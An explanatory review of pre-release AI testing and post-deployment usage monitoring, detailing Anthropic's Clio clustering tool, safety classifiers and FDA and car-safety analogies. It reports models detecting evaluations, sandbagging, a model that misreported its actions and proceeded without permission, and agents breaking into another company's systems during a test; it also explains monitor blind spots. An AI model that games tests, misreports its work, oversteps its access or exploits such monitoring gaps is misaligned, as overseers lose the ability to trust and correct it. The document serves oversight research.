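# Monitoring how AI models are used after release, as a complement to testing before it, and the comparison with car safety

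## Testing AI models before release and watching how they are used afterwards

In 2024, staff at Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic's rules allowed each request, but together the accounts were running a spam operation, and the company removed them.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the case as coordinated abuse, meaning misuse spread over many accounts or conversations that may each look harmless alone. Nobody could have found it by testing Claude's answers, because each one was fine on its own. It came to light because Anthropic studies how people use Claude after release, as well as testing it before.

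Pre-deployment testing is everything that developers and others do to find a model's dangers before its release. Usage monitoring is the study, by automated systems or people, of the requests that people send to a released model and the answers they get, to find harm or misuse. Testing before release is now common practice, but monitoring is less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and found few proven methods and no common vocabulary. The paper uses "monitoring" for any measurement of an AI system in at least partial operation, including measurement of server failures, legal compliance and effects on society. Usage monitoring is narrower and falls mostly under what the paper calls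 security monitoring, which watches for attacks and misuse.

### Tests before release

People in the industry call these tests "evals". The word most often means benchmarks, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes, but some people also use it for red-teaming and studies with human participants, which causes some confusion. These kinds of test are worth distinguishing because each is meant to answer a different question.

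Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method, to measure a model's performance and compare it with other models. Many benchmarks measure skill with multiple-choice questions or programming problems, and tests of conduct can take a similar form. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tests of whether Claude follows the company's usage policy on subjects such as self-harm. The scenarios include clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people review the grades. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, adds that benchmarks vary a good deal in quality.

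In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully to find out whether a determined person could get past its safeguards. Unlike a benchmark with fixed questions, red-teaming lets testers change their approach as they learn what the model refuses. The outcome depends heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get, and whether the model has access to tools. Failing to find harmful behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially when the team had little time or restricted access.

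Dangerous-capability tests examine whether a model has the knowledge to help with something like a cyberattack, even if it would refuse to. Testers ask how much the model could contribute to serious harm if someone got it to cooperate fully, and in particular how much it would add to what that person could do without it, which the field calls uplift. Anthropic runs such tests with government bodies and private companies for cyber harm and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies and governments base some of their most important release decisions on such results.

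Developers also have reasons to judge their own models favourably. In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer run tests of any of these kinds to check the developer's judgement of the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release (METR's summary is cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that a company's own staff have far better access to the model and its data, but outsiders are more likely to pursue a problem that the company would rather leave alone.

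Tamkin and colleagues write that assessments before release "can only test for issues we think to look for", so even good testers will not test for risks they haven't imagined. A general-purpose model can have many such risks. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users change their habits in response to a model and find new purposes for it, and that companies build it into products alongside other models and software. The same model can also give different answers to the same input, so a good answer in testing does not guarantee a good one after release.

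Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that models behave differently when the public uses them. If so, more tests of the same sort will not help much.

Testing before release and monitoring afterwards can inform each other. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that spammers could use it, and the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Data from use after release can also inform testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking past conversations with users, stripped of identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. Developers can then forecast how often the model will misbehave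 and compare the forecast with what happens after release.

### Layers of monitoring after release

Developers monitor usage in layers, which differ in how much traffic they cover at once and who can read it. The description below relies on Anthropic's unusually detailed published account of its own monitoring, and other companies may do things differently.

Safety classifiers are automated systems that label individual conversations as harmful or harmless according to a fixed policy. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once during a conversation, each for a particular kind of harm. When a classifier detects an apparent attempt to produce spam, for instance, the system can give Claude extra instructions to steer the reply, and in a few cases it can stop the reply entirely. Software does nearly all the reading of individual conversations, but a small number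 of authorised staff may open those the system has flagged.

Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the system wrongly flags. For example, Anthropic's classifiers flagged people who wanted advice on their CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details. A false negative is a harmful case that the system misses. Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which the company's policy forbids. Making a classifier stricter to reduce false negatives usually produces more false positives.

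Account review covers everything one customer does. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocuous pieces may get each piece past a classifier. For some risky uses, Anthropic therefore has software summarise each of a customer's exchanges and then examine the summaries together. Investigators also look for odd patterns, such as a sudden jump in an account's activity, and compare them with reports from other companies and posts on hacker forums. Reviewers can see who holds an account and how it has been used, and they can warn the customer or close the account.

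Neither of these layers is much use against an operation that runs through hundreds of accounts. To detect one, developers use software that groups conversations with similar meanings into clusters. Anthropic found the keyword spammers with its clustering tool, Clio. Analysts don't have to specify a harm in advance, because they look through the clusters for anything that seems odd. This gives them some chance of finding harms they hadn't thought of. Clustering has the opposite weakness to classifiers in that it can miss a single extreme case of misuse, which forms no pattern.

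What Anthropic's staff can see depends on why they are looking. When researchers study ordinary use, they see titles and summaries of clusters, and the software discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts. When the safety team uses the same tool, Anthropic removes that minimum and the automated check for private details in the summaries, and the team can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. The company excludes some customers entirely, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data.

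A company will learn of much of what goes wrong only if someone complains. A user who reports a bad answer sends the company that conversation and perhaps an account of the damage, which no classifier could supply. But users report only what they recognise as harm. Raman and colleagues stress how much this leaves out, since users don't see other people's answers and so can't tell if a model treats them slightly worse than others.

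Incident reporting allows monitoring outside the companies. Companies, users or others report harm from a released product to a body that collects the reports. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of this kind. It can reveal patterns across different companies' products, but it includes only cases that somebody noticed and thought worth submitting. It also doesn't show how often harm occurs. Fifty reports of harm might come from a thousand conversations or from a billion, so calculating a rate requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that exposure may be impossible to reconstruct later if nobody recorded it from the start.

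Most of this monitoring depends on traffic that passes through the developer's own computers. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot see how people use their copies and has to rely on outside reports.

### The comparison with cars

In the United States, manufacturers must certify that a new car meets federal safety standards before it goes on sale. The government and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also crash-test cars and publish ratings for buyers. Once cars are on the road, owners send complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, which investigates possible defects. Manufacturers recall and repair defective cars. The agency also counts road deaths and can use an estimate of the miles people drive to calculate a death rate. Regulators use the term "post-market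 surveillance" for monitoring a product's safety after it goes on sale.

The comparison is attractive because the car system worked, and part of it worked without legal compulsion. Frazier (2023) argued for an AI counterpart to IIHS in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*. He wrote that AI companies have a monopoly over the information outsiders need to judge the risks of their models, and that an independent body can press manufacturers to improve before any regulator acts by testing products and publishing the results. In 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media set up the Youth AI Safety Institute on this pattern, with a budget of $20 million a year. Duffy (2026) reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that Common Sense Media says they have no say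 in its research. Reed (2026) promises in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* that the institute will test chatbots as rigorously as others crash-test cars.

KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) describes an early test in which the institute's researchers opened more than a dozen ChatGPT accounts with teenage ages, linked them to parents' accounts and played teenagers in crisis. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, but the promised alerts to parents hardly ever arrived. OpenAI disputes the method, in part because the link between the accounts takes several hours to become active. The researchers could see only the conversations they had staged, so unlike OpenAI, they could not study how often real parents of teenagers miss an alert.

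Advocates of the comparison have mostly meant crash tests. Usage monitoring is closer to the part of the car safety system that operates after cars are sold, which includes complaints, recalls and death counts. AI has only fragments of such a system. Frazier concedes that a car crash is immediate and visible and has causes the public understands, whereas some harms from AI may build up over years.

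### Four views of monitoring

Few people would give up either testing or monitoring, but they disagree about how much to rely on monitoring, who should do it and what users lose by it. Some would rely mainly on testing before release, because they think a company should not first try out a dangerous product on the public. Others reply that real use has to be observed because no test reproduces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that evaluation before release is necessary but denies that it can be the "center of gravity for control". Some want monitoring to be publicly accountable, since the company that sells a model currently also decides what to look for in its traffic and how much to disclose. Privacy critics object that monitoring intrudes on people who tell chatbots things they would tell few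 others. They also object that another company could use similar tools for advertising or surveillance, a point made in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*.

These disagreements depend partly on evidence and partly on judgement. Two unresolved questions are how much of what people will do with a model testers can anticipate, and how much of the harm monitoring catches. Another is whether a company can learn from conversations without exposing the people who had them, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. There are also questions about who outside the company should see the data, and whether the lessons of car safety apply to a product that people use for thousands of unrelated purposes.

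## The view that testing before release should carry the most weight

People who hold this view want a developer to prove that a model is safe enough before the public can use it. They would prefer the developer to prove this to somebody with the power to refuse the release. Monitoring would then be a way to look for whatever the tests had missed.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Usage monitoring can find misuse only after it has started. Anthropic could discover its keyword spammers late without serious harm, because spam does limited damage and each discovery helps the company catch the next operation. Discovering a biological attack that late would be unacceptable, because closing the attacker's account would not take back the instructions. If the model were open-weight, the developer couldn't even withdraw it.

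OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, meaning the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to such harm, it also requires safeguards during development.

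These criteria also limit the argument. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, partly through rules on political campaigning and partly by investigating influence operations, which requires monitoring. That seems reasonable, since a company can break up an influence operation and learn from it. The requirement that a risk be measurable is more of a problem, because OpenAI can't set a threshold for a harm that nobody can measure, even though that harm may be irreversible. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, among the risks that don't yet meet its criteria, but a model that did this could spoil the tests for all the other risks.

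### Approval on the drug model

The usual model for a stricter system is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recounts how the agency gained its powers through scandals. After a medicine called sulfanilamide elixir killed more than a hundred people, including children, Congress in 1938 required companies to apply to the FDA with proof of a drug's safety before marketing it. The agency later refused to approve thalidomide, a morning sickness treatment that other countries had approved and that caused life-threatening birth defects. In 1962 Congress also made companies prove that their drugs work.

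Thalidomide is a good argument for requiring approval before sale, but the proof of its danger came from the harm it did to people in countries that had approved it. If a company released an AI model everywhere at once, no country could learn from another's mistake.

A drug company and the FDA agree in advance on a trial's end points, which are the outcomes it will measure. When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, they may accept a surrogate end point, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the patient goes into remission. The FDA then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, and the company cannot market the drug without its approval.

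AI Now, a research institute that studies the technology industry, argues that a regulator is most powerful before a product goes on sale, because the company needs its permission to earn anything. After a drug goes on sale, the FDA collects reports from doctors, insurers and manufacturers, searches health records for signs of harm, and can turn to recalls. But AI Now sees "a significant drop" by then in both the agency's ability to act and its record of success.

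American regulators have no comparable power over AI companies. They usually open a case after a news story, a whistleblower's complaint or an outside audit, often long after the harm occurred, and a rich company can budget for the fine. The Federal Trade Commission, which has done most of this work, had $430 million for all its duties in 2023, while the FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024.

An approval process also forces companies to produce evidence. One speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* calls approval "a logical point before risk proliferates" at which a regulator can obtain valuable information. The speaker also says the process has built up the FDA's expertise. AI Now contrasts this with red-teaming, in which a company typically chooses both the tests and how to score them.

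Without such a process, the public depends on companies to keep their promises. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies have already broken voluntary commitments, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". Commercial pressure is likely to grow once a model is on sale, because customers build products on it, withdrawing it costs revenue every day, and staff who see ambiguous signs in usage data have a reason to assume they are harmless. But competition also gives companies a reason to rush their tests before release. Commercial pressure is therefore a good argument for a check that outsiders control, but a weaker one for relying on a company's own tests.

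Strait's institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a detailed proposal in *Safe before sale* (2023). Researchers interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. They judged foundation models to be at least as complex, with risks potentially as severe. They recommend an approval gate, a point that a model cannot pass without a regulator's permission, with the burden of proof on the developer. Third parties would audit the model as part of the process, and some high-risk uses would need separate approval.

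*Safe before sale* devotes seven of its 16 recommendations to oversight after release. The institute wants companies to disclose incidents and near misses, and regulators to consider an ombudsman for complaints. It also recommends requiring companies to restrict or retire a model that proves harmful. The institute concedes that the FDA mostly judges products for narrow purposes, so its methods may miss the unexpected capabilities of a general-purpose model. It suggests more exploratory testing, and perhaps heavier monitoring duties to compensate.

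They also accept that the cost of compliance could keep small developers out and benefit large companies. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two of the critics AI Now quotes, go further and call FDA-style licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

The harder problem is deciding what the tests should measure. A cancer drug has a purpose, so a company and a regulator can agree on what success and harm would look like. The same is true of some AI products, and *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024. AI Now thinks drug-style regulation works best for such products, and doubts that anyone could list the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI. *Certified Safe* urges governments to give "earnest consideration" to requiring approval for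 frontier AI, the most capable models, but advises them to take several preparatory steps first.

OpenAI met the same problem in November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would work rather like a surrogate end point, but regulators could learn less from it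 than doctors can learn about a disease from a shrinking tumour, because a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

### Monitoring plans for AI health tools

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, report that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. This seems to confirm that companies neglect their duties after sale. A supporter of approval might say that if medical companies do so little under a powerful regulator, nobody should expect more from the makers of chatbots.

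The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Dolin and colleagues took it from Muralidharan and colleagues' 2024 review of "reporting gaps" in FDA-approved devices. Some companies may have monitored their products without reporting a plan, and others may have had a plan but never carried it out. Dolin and colleagues also limit their argument to models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and exclude language models.

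The statistic is no better as an argument for tests over monitoring, because the tools without a reported plan had all passed through the FDA's process. Dolin and colleagues use it to argue for more monitoring. A model that was accurate when the FDA examined it can become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment or starts to treat different patients. An average score may hide a decline that affects only one group of patients. Hospitals may also notice a decline late, since they often have to wait or pay for the confirmed diagnoses needed to check the model's answers.

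The figure does suggest that approval doesn't automatically lead to monitoring. A regulator could use its power before sale to secure better evidence afterwards, by refusing to approve a product until its maker has a credible plan for monitoring it. This fits what the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes.

### Government tests and safety cases in 2026

The United States has expanded government testing without giving the testers a veto. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that these agreements build on those from August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which CAISI has since renegotiated.

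The agreements let government evaluators examine models before release and assess them afterwards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

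This partly answers the complaint that companies grade their own models. But NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to block a release, so a developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can apparently release its model anyway. The FDA, by contrast, can keep a drug off the market.

OpenAI has proposed a check at an earlier stage. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A check at release could not have prevented that. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold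 for longer while it gathered evidence about how the model would behave.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case requires the developer to explain why the results justify going ahead.

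The journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team's safety case covers how the team trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors for problems during the run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to publish what it found.

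The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, so the procedure does little to address the commercial pressure that worries supporters of outside approval.

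By November OpenAI had extended its reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most settings after these reviews, because it does not want to depend on any one safeguard.

### Dangers that the tests cannot detect

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be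 unsafe. Stopping the release spared users a model with known faults, and was easier because OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month earlier and could still sell it.

OpenAI caught these faults because it had tests for them. The main objection to relying on testing before release is that it stops only the problems the tests can detect. In an earlier post, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no tester can draw out a model's capabilities and risks "the same way the internet inevitably will after deployment". The post recommends assuming that others will get further than the testers did, and setting the thresholds for action accordingly.

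Such a margin helps with dangers that testers already measure. If they find that a model gives a novice modest help with a pathogen, they can demand safeguards sooner, on the assumption that a determined user would get more help. Choosing the margin's width is partly a statistical question, because even a large set of tests can miss a rare failure. But no margin helps with a danger that nobody thought to measure, and a developer can change its model after approval. AI Now observes that a drug is a fixed object while many AI systems are not, so an approval may soon apply to a version that people no longer use.

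The case for requiring models to pass strict tests before release still holds when the risk is help with a biological weapon, because monitoring might not reveal the failure until after an attack. The case is much weaker for harms that testers have not imagined.

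## The view that real use has to be observed, and how Clio does it

Better testers could find some of the harms that tests now miss. But when the harm depends on how somebody uses an answer, testing the model on its own cannot show whether that answer is safe.

### Harm that depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people a harmful link or file. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it is never given the malicious file. A developer could therefore be sure of preventing phishing emails only by making the model refuse to write any emails.

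The same difficulty arises with disinformation, because someone running a campaign can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. It also arises with homework, because a request to explain a poem may not show whether it comes from a student's assignment. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. They also thought that the dangerous information was already easy to find online and that the laboratory work was the real obstacle. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and developers test for dangerous capabilities because it may change with each new model.

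The essay allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the person asking intends. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to any blanket rule and argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or setting around it. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor still see value in red-teaming, which they would use to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare.

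Monitoring helps because a reviewer can look back over an account's requests, and may know by then that the account's output appeared in a disinformation campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a much easier technical problem than building safety into the model. They add that the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may deter some people. But the developer can't see the phishing file either, and they rely most on defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners. They also acknowledge that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked.

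### Learning from each release

OpenAI's early experience suggests that developers are poor at guessing how people will misuse a model. When the company opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it worried most about influence operations. Propagandists had been known for long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that such limits had little effect on policy violations. By then the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, including some who were advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

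Medical spam is easy to imagine, and OpenAI's staff conceded that they had foreseen some of this misuse but not how common it would be. Testers can list spam as a risk, but they can't measure how many people will try it. The staff also found that academic benchmarks often didn't reflect the misuse they saw, partly because the benchmark questions didn't resemble what people type into a model.

OpenAI drew a general policy from this experience and calls it iterative deployment. It releases a model in stages to a growing number of people and uses what it learns to make the next model safer. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives the reason that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

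OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* connects the policy to a view of how AI will develop. If AI suddenly went from solving toy problems to transforming the world, experience with today's models would help little, and developers would need to treat even weak models with great caution. OpenAI followed that reasoning when it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects gradual progress, which would let people use each model to prepare for the next.

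Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who helped write its 2022 account, objected to this version. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and of leaning towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint concerns the burden of proof. Even if companies learn a great deal from releasing models, one can still expect them to show beforehand that a release is safe enough. OpenAI also earns money from releases, which is a reason to be careful with its claim that they help safety.

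Learning from mistakes works only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from. OpenAI accepts this and says it may limit some future models to trusted users or secure settings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), written after limited internal use, repeats that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. A company can therefore observe some real use before the public has access, but its employees are unlikely to try what a spammer or a fraudster would.

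### From conversations to clusters

Anthropic's clustering tool, Clio, uses Claude to read far more conversations than the company's staff could. Tamkin and colleagues describe each step in enough detail for other companies to build something similar. The eight invented conversations below, each from a different account, illustrate the process.

| | Request | Summary | Position | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
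| 1 | Why does my loop never stop? | Fix a loop in a program | (1, 8) | 1 |
| 2 | My script crashes on empty files | Find out why a program crashes | (2, 9) | 1 |
| 3 | Write code to get into my neighbour's router | Write a program to break into a router | (3, 7) | 4 |
| 4 | Praise this blender as if I'd bought it | Write a positive review of a blender | (9, 8) | 2 |
| 5 | Give me a five-star blender review | Write a positive review of a blender | (9, 9) | 2 |
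| 6 | The same request in Spanish | Write a positive review of a blender | (9, 7) | 2 |
| 7 | What can I cook with lentils? | Suggest a lentil recipe | (4, 1) | 1 |
| 8 | I need a vegetarian dinner for six | Plan a vegetarian dinner | (6, 1) | 1 |

**Facets.** Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and extracts several attributes, called facets, from each. Ordinary code can count the turns. For other facets, a small Claude model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted overall. It answers in English, in at most two sentences, and leaves out names and other proper nouns to protect privacy. The Spanish request therefore gets the same summary as the English ones. But the summaries also omit the blender's brand, so an analyst couldn't tell from them whether the three accounts were promoting one product. Claude also scores how concerning each conversation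 is, from 1 for harmless to 5 for one that needs immediate review.

Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The numbers are like coordinates, with summaries of similar meaning close together. The table uses two invented coordinates per conversation to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

**Clustering.** Clio then groups nearby summaries with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k. The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

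J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of conversation i, and mᵢ is the centre of its cluster, which is the average position of the conversations in it. J is the sum of the squared distances between the conversations and their centres. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until no conversation changes cluster. The result can depend on the starting centres, because the algorithm may stop at a grouping that doesn't have the lowest possible J.

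Suppose k is 3 and the provisional centres are conversations 1, 4 and 7. The algorithm groups the three programming requests, the three reviews and the two meals, so J is 13. Moving the centres to (2, 8), (9, 8) and (5, 1) reduces J to 8. Nothing changes on the next pass, so the algorithm stops.

If k were 4, the best grouping would put the router request in its own cluster and reduce J to 5. In research on ordinary use, Clio would then discard that cluster because it came from only one account. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample and can use many thousands of clusters. It keeps the exact values secret because they could help people work out how much coordinated activity would go undetected.

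**Naming.** A larger Claude model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then names the cluster. The outside summaries help it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. It might name the invented clusters "Fix faults in short programs", "Write positive reviews of a blender" and "Suggest vegetarian meals". The first name would not show that its cluster includes the router request.

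**Hierarchy.** Thousands of clusters are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges them under broader headings. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best and then renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats these steps until the top level has few enough categories. Each round is meant to reduce the number of clusters by the same factor. With L levels, that factor is (bottom clusters ÷ top clusters)^(1/(L − 1)), so going from 1,000 clusters to 10 in three levels means a factor of 10, with about 100 clusters in the middle level. In the example, Claude might put the programming and meal clusters under "Solve everyday practical problems" and the reviews under "Write promotional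 text".

Analysts can browse this hierarchy as a tree or view the clusters on a map, for which another algorithm, UMAP, reduces the 768 coordinates to two. (The invented conversations already have only two.) Analysts can zoom in, read the cluster names and colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or concern. In the example, the programming and review clusters both have an average concern of 2. An analyst might still notice that three accounts all want praise for a blender, and ask the safety team to investigate. The router request is more worrying, but the two harmless conversations in its cluster lower the average.

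### How accurate Clio is and what it costs

Anthropic tested the whole process on synthetic conversations whose topics it already knew. Its researchers chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subjects and write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the topics. The researchers then gave it the list of 20 and had it assign each cluster to one. Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

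On a further 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84% across 18 topics. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude was evasive both when it wrote the transcripts and when it analysed them. Some of the topics also overlapped. The lower figure is more relevant to a safety team, which cares most about such conversations.

The test was easier than real monitoring. Claude wrote each transcript to fit a topic, while real users change the subject and use slang and sarcasm. Claude models also summarised the transcripts, and they may have found text by another Claude model unusually easy to classify. Each topic had almost 1,000 transcripts on average, far more than a small group of abusers might contribute to a large sample. Nobody in the synthetic conversations was trying to avoid detection.

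The 94% figure also doesn't measure how well Clio discovers something new, because the researchers gave it the answers to choose from. When they let Clio create its own categories for the same transcripts, the results were mostly sensible but sometimes vague. For example, it put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. On the harmful transcripts, its largest category for requests about academic cheating was about cheating and avoiding detection, which was specific enough that an analyst could have acted on it.

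Anthropic's checks on real traffic are more reassuring, though smaller. Reviewers read 200 conversations and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. The figure was 93% for the 100 conversations sampled at random and 98% for the 100 that had already triggered the company's safety systems. Because the random sample was small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Most of the errors occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left some requests out. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

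These results are good evidence that Clio can describe what large numbers of people do with Claude. They don't show what fraction of abuse it finds, because that would require knowing how much it missed. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as a source of leads, and Anthropic doesn't automatically close accounts based on a cluster.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, with $45 of the total spent on summarising them. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. It covers only the use of Claude at 2024 prices and leaves out staff time. If conversations averaged 10,000 tokens, the same calculation would give about $274, still a small sum for a company.

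### What people asked Claude

Anthropic used Clio to study one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, sampled over eight days in October 2024. Building websites and mobile apps was the largest category, with more than 10% of conversations. Writing, research and education were also common. In smaller clusters, people wanted to interpret their dreams, improve traffic flow or have Claude run a game of Dungeons & Dragons.

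In a separate sample of about 2.3 million conversations, use differed by language. For example, elderly care was a more common subject in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in the sample as a whole. A developer that tested its model mainly in English might give such conversations too little attention.

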